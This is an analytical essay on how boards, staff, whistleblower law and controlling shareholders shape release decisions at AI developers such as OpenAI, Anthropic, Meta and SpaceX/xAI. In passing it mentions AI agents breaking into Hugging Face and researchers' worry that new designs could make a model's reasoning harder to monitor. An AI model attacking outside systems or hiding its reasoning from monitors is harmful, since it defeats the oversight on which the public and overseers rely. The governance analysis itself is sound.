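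Deutsche Telekom is also an exceptional case, with arrangements that Haipeter and colleagues call particularly far-reaching. They report that most research finds German works councils react to new technology instead of helping to design it, and that councils in smaller companies often lack the time and technical knowledge to do more. A case study of one well-resourced council shows that employees can negotiate a veto over AI, but it can't show how often they would use that veto well.

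### What carries over to an AI developer

The evidence on investment is the most useful to an AI company. In the German study, workers held a third of the board seats, with no visible harm to investment. One employee director on a board of nine would have a smaller share of the votes, so an investor who claims that a single seat would ruin a developer should have to explain why.

This reassurance is limited because the worker directors in these studies changed little, and investors may have tolerated them for that reason. No result from Germany, Finland or Norway shows how investors would respond to an employee director who regularly persuaded a board to delay its most valuable product.

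The Finnish findings on information probably apply to AI companies too, since their directors also depend on what staff know. The findings support giving an employee director full access to the release file and the safety committee. They also suggest that a company could get part of the benefit even if the employee director had no vote, although Finnish representatives mostly raised ordinary workplace matters that management had little reason to suppress.

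The effect on rare catastrophes is much harder to predict, and even good data would not settle it soon. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a 1% chance of a disaster each year and that an employee director would halve it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ 0.005² ≈ 4,700

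company-years of data in each group. Three developers with employee directors and three without would take more than 1,500 years to provide that much. A company that waits for proof that employee directors prevent disasters will never appoint one, and a company that has one will not be able to prove that it worked.

Employees of AI developers also have different incentives from the workers in these studies. A German factory worker who depends on one employer has good reason to want it to survive, even if that means somewhat less profit. AI researchers can often find well-paid work at a rival. This may make an employee director braver, because losing the job is less of a threat. It may also make the director less concerned about what happens to the company in ten years, and more likely to resign than to spend months arguing with the board.

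Large shareholdings probably matter more. Workers paid mainly in wages gain little if a risky decision succeeds but can lose their jobs if it fails. Staff with valuable shares also gain from success, so the European studies may overstate how cautious an employee director at an AI developer would be.

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Employee directors have a reason to prevent layoffs, since layoffs hurt the people who elected them, but no comparable group of voters would reward them for protecting the public. They would have to care about public safety for other reasons, which is why how candidates are nominated matters so much.

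A developer that creates such a seat should collect better evidence than these studies provide. It could record when the employee director first learned of each planned release, whether other directors already knew, and which tests or conditions the board added after the director's questions. The developer would have useful results after a dozen releases. It should judge the seat by these records rather than by how often the director dissents, because German supervisory boards usually vote unanimously even when workers hold many seats.

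## How safety staff reach the board without a seat

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. It is not publicly known whether any director heard the warning.

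A company can let staff reach the board without going through their managers or holding a board seat. Developers already use some of the routes below and could borrow the others from older industries.

| Route | Who hears the concern | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Internal advisory group | Management, and the board if it asks | Management picks the members and can reject their advice |
| Safety head who reports to the committee | The safety committee | Management usually controls that person's job |
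| Private session without management | The safety committee | Directors have to invite the right people |
| Anonymous channel | Whoever runs it | Directors may be unable to ask follow-up questions |
| Disclosure outside the company | Regulators, lawmakers or the public | It often comes late, and legal protection is narrow |

American rules require large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A safety head with the same position at an AI company could tell the committee about a bad test result without first clearing it with management. Management should also need the committee's consent to dismiss or reassign the safety head.

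Private sessions with safety staff should be modeled on those of audit committees, which the New York Stock Exchange requires to meet a company's internal auditors separately from management. No frontier developer is known to guarantee its safety staff such a meeting. It should be a fixed item on the agenda, because if it happens only on request, management can tell from the request that something is wrong.

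OpenAI's board announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024. Anonymity gives little protection on a small team, since a report about a test that only four people ran points to those four. If company lawyers read the report first, management may also have prepared a response before the directors learn of the concern.

### OpenAI's advisory bodies

At OpenAI, safety staff's main formal route to the board is through the Safety Advisory Group, which advises management on releases but cannot block them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversees how management handles that advice, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not clearly require anyone to tell the SSC when management has rejected a recommendation. A rule that sent every rejected recommendation to the SSC before launch would add almost no work.

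In April 2025 the group was chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson said the one-year terms were meant to balance continuity with fresh perspectives, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rotation brings in new people, but it also means that a chair who challenges management will soon return to an ordinary job under the same managers.

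Management can also reorganise the teams whose work the group relies on. OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry from his job as head of preparedness in July 2024, and his successor had left the role by the following April. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company disbanded the team in 2026 and transferred its seven employees. OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Companies reorganise for many reasons, and the same people may continue their work elsewhere. But a committee that relied on one team's warnings would have to find out who now gives them.

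Much less is public about the Mission Advisory Council. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October addressed it as one of the bodies with oversight responsibility for safety. However, the Preparedness Framework gives it no part in release decisions, and no known public charter sets out its members or powers.

### Anthropic's noncompliance reports

Under the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff can anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of a possible violation of the policy. The company promises to protect them from retaliation, investigate, and correct any violation it confirms. The officer regularly updates the board on substantial cases and overall trends. The process must include a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism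 of a company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public.

The exception for the officer's own conduct is important because the officer shares release decisions with the chief executive, so a complaint that a release broke the policy will often be a complaint about the officer. The exception does not mention the chief executive. Staff should be able to send any such complaint straight to a director without first working out whose conduct it concerns.

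The process covers breaches of the policy, but a model can be dangerous without breaching it. This gap grew in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. An engineer who thinks the safeguards are too weak now has fewer fixed commitments to cite. The internal review of Anthropic's Risk Reports may be a better route, because the reviewers' criticism also reaches the board, though usually after management has decided.

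### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, and Balesni worked on alignment evaluations.

All three had pushed OpenAI to move more cautiously. Korbak and Balesni were particularly worried about new designs that could make a model's written reasoning less informative and the model therefore harder to monitor. In August, Balesni and some colleagues proposed that AI companies agree not to build them. He discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. He had therefore already reached a director informally.

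On September 1 the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Balesni says investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had helped METR analyse records of the attack. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the Signal app. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

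Each researcher reports a different explanation from the company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was dismissed over an executive's email. She said she had received access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and had reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings about monitoring. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*, Balesni thinks the company punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

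OpenAI rejects this. In its October 9 statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI told Huo that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong. OpenAI says it generally keeps personnel matters private. The researchers say they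 never received a written explanation.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor. They also wanted a public commitment to open discussion and clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back, or for the committee to stop a particular release.

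Management replied in an internal memo, in which an unnamed research leader said the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, which partly meets the first request. There is no publicly known reply from the SSC or either advisory body, and no publicly known independent inquiry into the dismissals.

The twenty House Democrats took up the case in their letter of October 29. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. The letter gave OpenAI until November 13 to answer 11 sets of questions, and no public answer is known. Three days after that deadline, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging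 Face attack, which he blamed on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) does not connect the suit to the dismissals.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can break a rule, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against a critic than against anyone else. To find out, someone would have to review the evidence and compare the case with how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or talked to METR. The SSC could hire a law firm to do this and publish a summary that protects confidential details. Even if management acted properly, the SSC has a practical reason to do so, because employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may stop telling outsiders, and perhaps directors, what they have seen.

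OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute with Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, whom it dismissed in 2024 partly over a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner claimed that this was normal at the company, and several dozen former colleagues agreed, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #8*. He has also said that OpenAI had previously given him a formal warning for sending directors a memo about weak security. The company denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Although this account comes mainly from Aschenbrenner's side, an employee who has heard it may hesitate to write to a director.

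### Open letters and a donation

Staff have also publicly called for changes to company policy. In June 2024, a group that included seven former and four current OpenAI employees published the "Right to Warn" letter. Most of the current employees signed anonymously. Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reported that the letter asked AI companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, tolerate open criticism, protect staff who raise concerns publicly, and create an anonymous way to reach the board. The letter also said that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

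Whistleblowers followed in July with a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's severance and nondisclosure agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). Senators then demanded that OpenAI remove any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. The company said it had already taken non-disparagement terms out of its departure process, as Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported. Public pressure seems to work fairly well on contracts, which outsiders can read and a company can change in a day. It came too late to help staff who had worried about GPT-4o's short safety tests, because that model had launched in May.

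The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, which had many more signatories, asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could catch up. Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). Korbak and colleagues say that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. By mid-September both Altman and Dario Amodei had endorsed the idea of pacing, although an Anthropic researcher's public resignation after the letter probably influenced them too.

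The signatories helped change what executives were willing to say, but that is different from influencing a release. They addressed a government, named no model and put no decision before any board. OpenAI still released Astra less than two months later. The company's researchers seem to have had more effect on GPT-6.1 Astra, when they raised concerns about that model internally.

OpenAI employees also got the company's president, Greg Brockman, to drop a political donation. He had planned to give an additional $25 million, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026) follows the dispute through internal Slack messages. Staff clearly won on a question of policy, but the donation was easier to oppose than a model release. Employees could judge it without test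 results, and cancelling it did not delay a product or reduce the value of their shares.

Employees have this influence because few people have their skills. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, cites one technologist's estimate that perhaps 100 people know how to build a state-of-the-art model. The investor argues that a few committed employees can shape development, but concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. Collective pressure takes time to organise, and people who know a model is dangerous often cannot tell their colleagues why.

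### What the law protects

No general American law protects people who warn about dangerous AI. The table compares California's law, a federal bill and the European rules.

| Rule | Who gets protection | Protected disclosures | Must reports reach directors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California, in force since January 2026 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 | Yes, every quarter at large developers |
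| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to deal with serious dangers | No |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act | No |

SB 53 protects an employee who discloses a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate it. A developer may not punish the employee or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

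The definitions leave large gaps. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A product engineer who finds a problem may not count as someone responsible for safety incidents, though California's older whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the government or a manager. The new provisions do not protect contractors, or reports made to outside evaluators or journalists.

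In the OpenAI dispute, the law would therefore probably not protect Korbak's messages to METR as such, but it might protect his internal warnings about monitoring. He would need to have had good reason to believe the warnings concerned a catastrophic danger, and to show that they contributed to his dismissal. None of the three is publicly known to have brought a claim.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these staff, give each person who reports a concern a monthly update, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it. The quarterly rule is a useful minimum, but it is too slow for a release. A warning that arrives the day after one summary could reach the board three months later, when the model is already on sale. At OpenAI, the rule applies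 to the directors of the company that develops the models, so Kolter and Christiano would depend on their observer rights to see the reports.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it is not known to have become law. It would let a person who suffers retaliation complain to the Labor Department, and go to federal court if the department does not decide within 180 days. A successful claimant could get the job back and twice the lost pay. Unlike SB 53, it would cover contractors and staff without safety duties.

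The EU's whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to its substance within three months. Workers may also go straight to the authorities, and the European Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. The directive protects public disclosure in narrower circumstances, such as imminent danger. It may be of little help to a researcher who works for an American company in San Francisco.

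American law also requires listed companies' audit committees to set up confidential, anonymous channels for employees' concerns about accounting, and developers could copy this arrangement. Since its November listing, Anthropic has had to give an accountant who suspects false revenue figures a route to independent directors. The same law protects employees who report securities fraud, so it could cover someone who says the company misled investors about safety, but it does not cover someone who simply thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

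### A channel compared with a seat

One clear advantage of a protected channel over an employee director is that anyone eligible can use it. An evaluator or a security engineer can describe a problem directly, whereas an elected colleague would first have to hear about it and understand it. The person reporting also doesn't take on a director's duties of confidentiality and loyalty.

The channel cannot give staff a vote or any certainty that someone will read their warning in time. Legal protection also comes late, because courts act only after retaliation. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in unvested shares if dismissed, thinks a report carries a 10% risk of dismissal, and expects a 50% chance of recovering the money in court. The expected loss is 0.10 × 0.50 × $2 million, or $100,000, before counting legal costs and perhaps years of litigation. The benefit of a timely warning goes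 almost entirely to other people. An employee director with a contractual right to keep the seat has less to fear, although the director's job and reputation are still at risk.

A company can make the channel much more useful without a new law. The chair of the safety committee should receive every report about an unreleased model within a day, at the same time as management. The release file should list all unresolved reports, and the committee should not vote until it has discussed them with someone other than the executive criticised in them. If the company also has an employee director, that director can follow up reports from staff who are afraid to give their names.

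## How shareholders can overrule the board

A timely safety warning to the committee matters only if the committee's decision stands. Shareholders cannot order a release, but they can replace the directors who refused it. Even investors without votes can make a refusal very expensive.

### Six means of pressure

| Means | Needs a majority of votes? | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Electing or removing directors | Yes | Weeks to a year |
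| Acting by written consent | Yes | A day at a private company, several weeks at a listed one |
| Using consent rights in a contract | No | Immediate |
| Suing | No | Months to years |
| Withholding money or computing power | No | Days to months |
| Hiring the staff away | No | Days |

Shareholders normally elect directors once a year. A majority can usually remove directors sooner, but it needs either a special meeting or a way to act without one. Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice of a meeting.

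Shareholders with enough votes to pass a measure can do so without a meeting by signing a written consent, unless the company's charter forbids this. A shareholder with 51% of the votes can act alone this way, whereas the board can act in writing only if every director signs. At a listed company, federal rules generally require giving the other shareholders 20 days' notice before the action takes effect.

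Some investors have contractual consent rights. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that venture capital firms that fund a start-up usually get board seats, influence over the hiring and firing of senior managers, and vetoes over certain major decisions. An investor with a veto over new shares could refuse to approve the next fundraising until the board ended a safety delay, though it could not end the delay directly.

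A shareholder can sue the board, sometimes with only a small stake. A suit over a delayed release would probably fail, because the business judgment rule protects informed directors, but the threat of one could still worry a board.

Frontier developers constantly need money and computing power, so those who supply them have influence even without votes. An investor that has promised money in instalments may be able to withhold one, and a cloud company can decline to add capacity. Their contracts determine what they can withhold, so directors should read those contracts before they have to refuse a release.

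A competitor can also hire the people who built a model. Hiring them does not give the competitor the model's weights, but with enough computing power they could build something similar.

### How 13.5% of Meta's shares carry 60.8% of the votes

Some technology companies have two classes of shares so that founders can sell most of the company and still control it. At Meta, a Class A share has one vote and a Class B share has ten. Meta's proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before they vote, lists about 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares as of April 1 (Meta, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares.

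His shares make up about 13.5% of the total. They carry 3,419 million of the 5,620 million votes, or 60.8%.

If a founder holds a fraction *b* of all the shares, all of them Class B, and everyone else holds Class A, the founder's share of the votes is

10*b* ÷ (1 + 9*b*).

This is more than half when *b* is above 1/11, or about 9.1%. Zuckerberg could therefore sell nearly a third of his shares and keep his majority, as long as the shares he sold became Class A shares.

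Zuckerberg can elect every director, even one whom most other shareholders oppose. John Elkann officially won 82.7% of the vote in May 2026, but a newsletter analysis, *Meta AGM Results*, estimates that he won only 44.6% of the votes not cast by Zuckerberg. Meta warns investors that its share structure limits Class A shareholders' ability to influence corporate matters, according to a disclosure quoted by ICCR (2026), a coalition of religious and other investors.

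### Alphabet and xAI's owner

Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Sergey Brin has 25.3%, according to Alphabet's proxy statement (2026). Together they have 52.7%, so they can outvote all other shareholders if they agree. If they disagreed about a safety committee, the other shareholders would decide.

Alphabet's proxy statement calls founders Page and Brin and chief executive Sundar Pichai its "employee directors". The founders each draw a salary of $1 a year and together control the company's elections, so they have little in common with a worker-elected director. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data company, explains that Alphabet pays ordinary employees in Class C stock, which carries no votes.

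SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2, 2026, so SpaceX's board has ultimate control over xAI's Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Elon Musk's voting power after the June share sale at about 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks used their option to buy more shares. That is enough to "elect or eject" a majority of the board (Fortune, 2026). Musk held only 42.5% of the equity, according to To Vima.

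| Company | Who controls the votes | Share of votes | What could end that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | Selling more than about a third of his shares |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | A disagreement between them, or modest sales by either |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 82% | Losing his majority of the Class B shares |

SpaceX's rules give Musk protections that Zuckerberg lacks at Meta. SpaceX's Class B shareholders separately elect, and can remove, 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists, according to CII (2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors. Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board if he held a majority of the remaining Class B shares.

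Deccan Chronicle reported from the filing that only SpaceX's Class B shareholders, not its board, can dismiss Elon Musk as chief executive. Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called this "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, because boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. A board without that power has much less leverage in an argument over a model. Outside shareholders can do little to help, because SpaceX requires them to arbitrate disputes and has stricter rules on shareholder proposals, To Vima reports.

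A founder with a safe majority of the votes can also delay a model without worrying that investors will replace him, and Zuckerberg did delay one of Meta's Muse models. But the delay lasts only as long as the founder wants it to, and no director can enforce it.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders can put resolutions to a vote at the annual meeting. Most are only requests, so the board may ignore them even if they pass. Several resolutions in 2026 were about AI, but none of those below asked for a board vote on releases. The Meta results come from Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), and the estimates for outside shareholders come from the two analyses already mentioned.

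| Resolution | Overall support | Estimated support among outside shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Meta: report on how it oversees data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta: data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Meta: end unequal voting rights | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet: report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
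| Alphabet: report on how it oversees data used for AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet: one vote per share | 31.1% | 95.9% |

Neither company publishes results by share class, so the analysts estimated outside support by subtracting Zuckerberg's votes at Meta, and all the Class B votes at Alphabet, from the votes against each resolution. If some of these shares did not vote, or supported the resolution, true outside support is lower than the estimate. Nearly all of Meta's Class B shares were represented at the meeting, so the main uncertainty there is how Zuckerberg voted. ICCR supported a proposal to publish results by share class, which would have removed this uncertainty. It failed with 20.1% of the vote, although an estimated 64.7% of the outside vote favoured it.

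All of the AI resolutions would have failed even without the founders' votes. Outside shareholders overwhelmingly want equal voting rights, but most did not support these AI proposals, so giving them control would not necessarily make either board more cautious about releases.

The Alphabet charter proposal came closest to addressing board oversight but received the least support of the three. One possible reason is that Alphabet had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which met once that year and which the board cited in opposing the proposal.

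### OpenAI, November 17 to 22, 2023

OpenAI's investors had no voting rights in 2023. A nonprofit controlled the company, and only the nonprofit's six directors could choose their successors or remove Altman. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, much of it as computing power, but had no board seat.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the six, had considered this for at least a year. In October 2025, he testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Three directors left during 2023, which gave him the opportunity. He sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. He testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

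On Friday, November 17, Sutskever and the three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, voted to remove Altman. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but wanted him to stay as president. Brockman was not at the meeting. Publicly, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, and it named Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did. Brockman quit that day, and so did three senior researchers, including Aleksander Madry, the head of preparedness.

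By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing the board to reinstate Altman. Employees had money at stake because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the turmoil put the sale in doubt. Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a merger that weekend in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the idea, and the merger did not happen.

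Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She had a serious legal argument, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, not to the survival of the business.

Negotiations failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch, and she returned to her old job.

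On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Fan and Nguyen report that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter the same day. Later press reports counted more than 700 signatories out of about 770 employees. The signatories threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and Brockman and then resigned. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and a Microsoft executive later publicly promised to match their pay. Murati headed the list, and Sutskever signed too.

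The two sides announced a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, California time. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, whom the letter had proposed, and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. The other directors left. A law firm hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

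The directors gave way because their legal authority covered only OpenAI itself. They could have kept Altman out, but they might have been left with almost no staff. Microsoft already had broad rights to OpenAI's technology, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said it could continue the work on its own. If the board had held out, the same people might have built the same models at a company where it had no say.

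### Did the check fail, or did the board misuse it?

One interpretation is that investors and staff defeated a legitimate check. Nobody showed that the board had exceeded its powers, and the people who reversed its decision had a financial interest in doing so. Toner and McCauley wrote in 2024 that their experience had convinced them self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

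The other interpretation is that the board used a sound power badly. Sutskever's testimony supports this. He said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal. Much of his evidence was secondhand. The directors also lacked a successor who would stand by them. Murati had supplied evidence against Altman, and Khaleej Times reported that she said at the 2026 trial that he had sown "chaos". Yet three days after the board appointed her, she was leading the demand for his return.

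The board's poor explanation probably did the most damage. The board gave employees one vague sentence to weigh against losing their chief executive and possibly their share sale. Toner has said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. That is a good reason for secrecy before the vote, but not for saying so little afterwards. The board would have had a stronger position if, on the first day, it had given written examples of what management had not told it.

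Both interpretations seem partly right. The board's mistakes explain how it lost in five days, but even a well-prepared board would have faced Microsoft's offer and a workforce with shares to sell. Nobody knows how many employees would have left, because the board gave in before they had to choose.

The episode is also a limited guide to a dispute over a release. Shear said publicly that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A committee that holds back a model does not remove the chief executive, and a month's delay costs staff much less than a cancelled share sale might. The committee would therefore be more likely to survive a fight over a release, especially if it published its reasons and said what would end the delay. Pressure on it would grow if the delay lasted long enough to threaten the next fundraising round.

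Boards can prepare for this by agreeing on an interim chief executive who has seen the evidence and accepted the job knowing about the likely backlash. They can also negotiate contracts that stop investors from withholding money or computing power because of a safety delay. Preventing a rival from hiring the staff is much harder, since California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable.

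### Delaware law and controlling shareholders

Directors who resist a controlling shareholder can expect little help from Delaware law. In 2019, directors of the retailer Sears Hometown planned to liquidate a large part of the business. The controlling shareholder, Eddie Lampert, used written consent to remove two directors and change the bylaws to make the plan very hard to approve. The Court of Chancery ruled in 2024 that this intervention was lawful because he had acted in good faith and on reasonable grounds, although it found his later buyout of the other shareholders unfair.

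The same reasoning would probably protect a founder who replaced a safety committee because he sincerely thought a model was safe. But the court held that a controlling shareholder who uses votes to change how the company is run must not harm it knowingly or through gross negligence.

Delaware weakened that limit in March 2025 by passing SB 21. Controlling shareholders no longer have to pay damages for carelessness, only for breaches such as disloyalty or bad faith. A court might still be able to block a reckless intervention, but a founder who attempts one now faces less financial risk.

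SB 21 also made it easier to approve deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as a contract to rent computing power from the founder's other business. Approval by a committee of independent directors, or by a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders, is now generally enough to protect the deal from challenge. Only buyouts that take a company private need both. The law also presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found him or her independent under stock exchange rules, which makes it harder to challenge a director's independence in court because of a friendship with the founder. These rules matter for a release mainly when the founder's other companies would profit from it, since a release is not usually a deal with the controlling shareholder.

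The law defines a controlling shareholder as someone with a majority of the votes, the right to elect most of the board, or at least a third of the votes together with managerial power over the company. Neither Page nor Brin meets this definition alone. They would count as controlling Alphabet only if they had an agreement or understanding to act together.

SB 21 also reduced shareholders' access to company records, mostly limiting inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. A shareholder who suspects that a founder pressured the safety committee by text message will find it harder to prove, so committee members should make sure any such pressure appears in the minutes.

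Section 122(18), which Delaware added to its corporation law in 2024, allows a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without that shareholder's consent. The legislature passed it after the Court of Chancery struck down a similar agreement for taking too much power from the board. An investor might now ask a company to promise not to delay any finished model by more than 60 days without the investor's approval. Directors would still owe fiduciary duties when deciding whether to sign, and the contract could not do anything the company's charter could not lawfully do. Once signed, though, it could bind directors who joined later.

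A cautious shareholder could use the same section to demand the opposite promise, that the company will not release a dangerous model until the safety committee approves it. A director should ask to see all such agreements before joining the committee.

SpaceX is a Texas company, so neither of these Delaware rules applies to it. Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies.

### A test for any safety committee

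A safety committee's independence depends on who could replace its members right after it refused a release, how quickly, and by what vote.

The full board can usually change a committee's membership the same day by a simple majority. If the directors refuse, the outcome depends on who can replace them. At Meta, Zuckerberg could do so alone. At Alphabet, Page and Brin would have to agree, and they would need a shareholder meeting because the company does not allow shareholders to act by written consent. At SpaceX, Musk has enough Class B shares to replace 51% of the directors, who could then appoint a new committee. In practice, asking directors to resign might achieve the same result within hours.

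A majority of the OpenAI foundation's board could replace the committee's members. A majority of Anthropic's board could presumably do the same, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of those directors.

If one person who wants the release can replace the committee within a month, the committee's refusal is only strong advice. The refusal may still be useful, because when a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement with the company, it generally has to disclose the disagreement within four business days and publish any letter the director writes about it. A founder who forces out a committee may therefore have to explain why to investors, staff and regulators.

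A company could also require any hold on a release to stay in force for 60 days after the committee's membership changes. The rule should be in the charter, because a majority shareholder can usually rewrite the bylaws alone, while amending a Delaware charter requires both board approval and a shareholder vote. A founder could replace the board first and then amend the charter, but that would take longer and more people would notice.

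## Trusts, foundations and special shares that limit shareholder power

A charter rule that protects a safety committee for 60 days delays a controlling shareholder but does not remove its control. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to limit that control by letting bodies not run for profit choose directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit foundation chooses all of OpenAI's.

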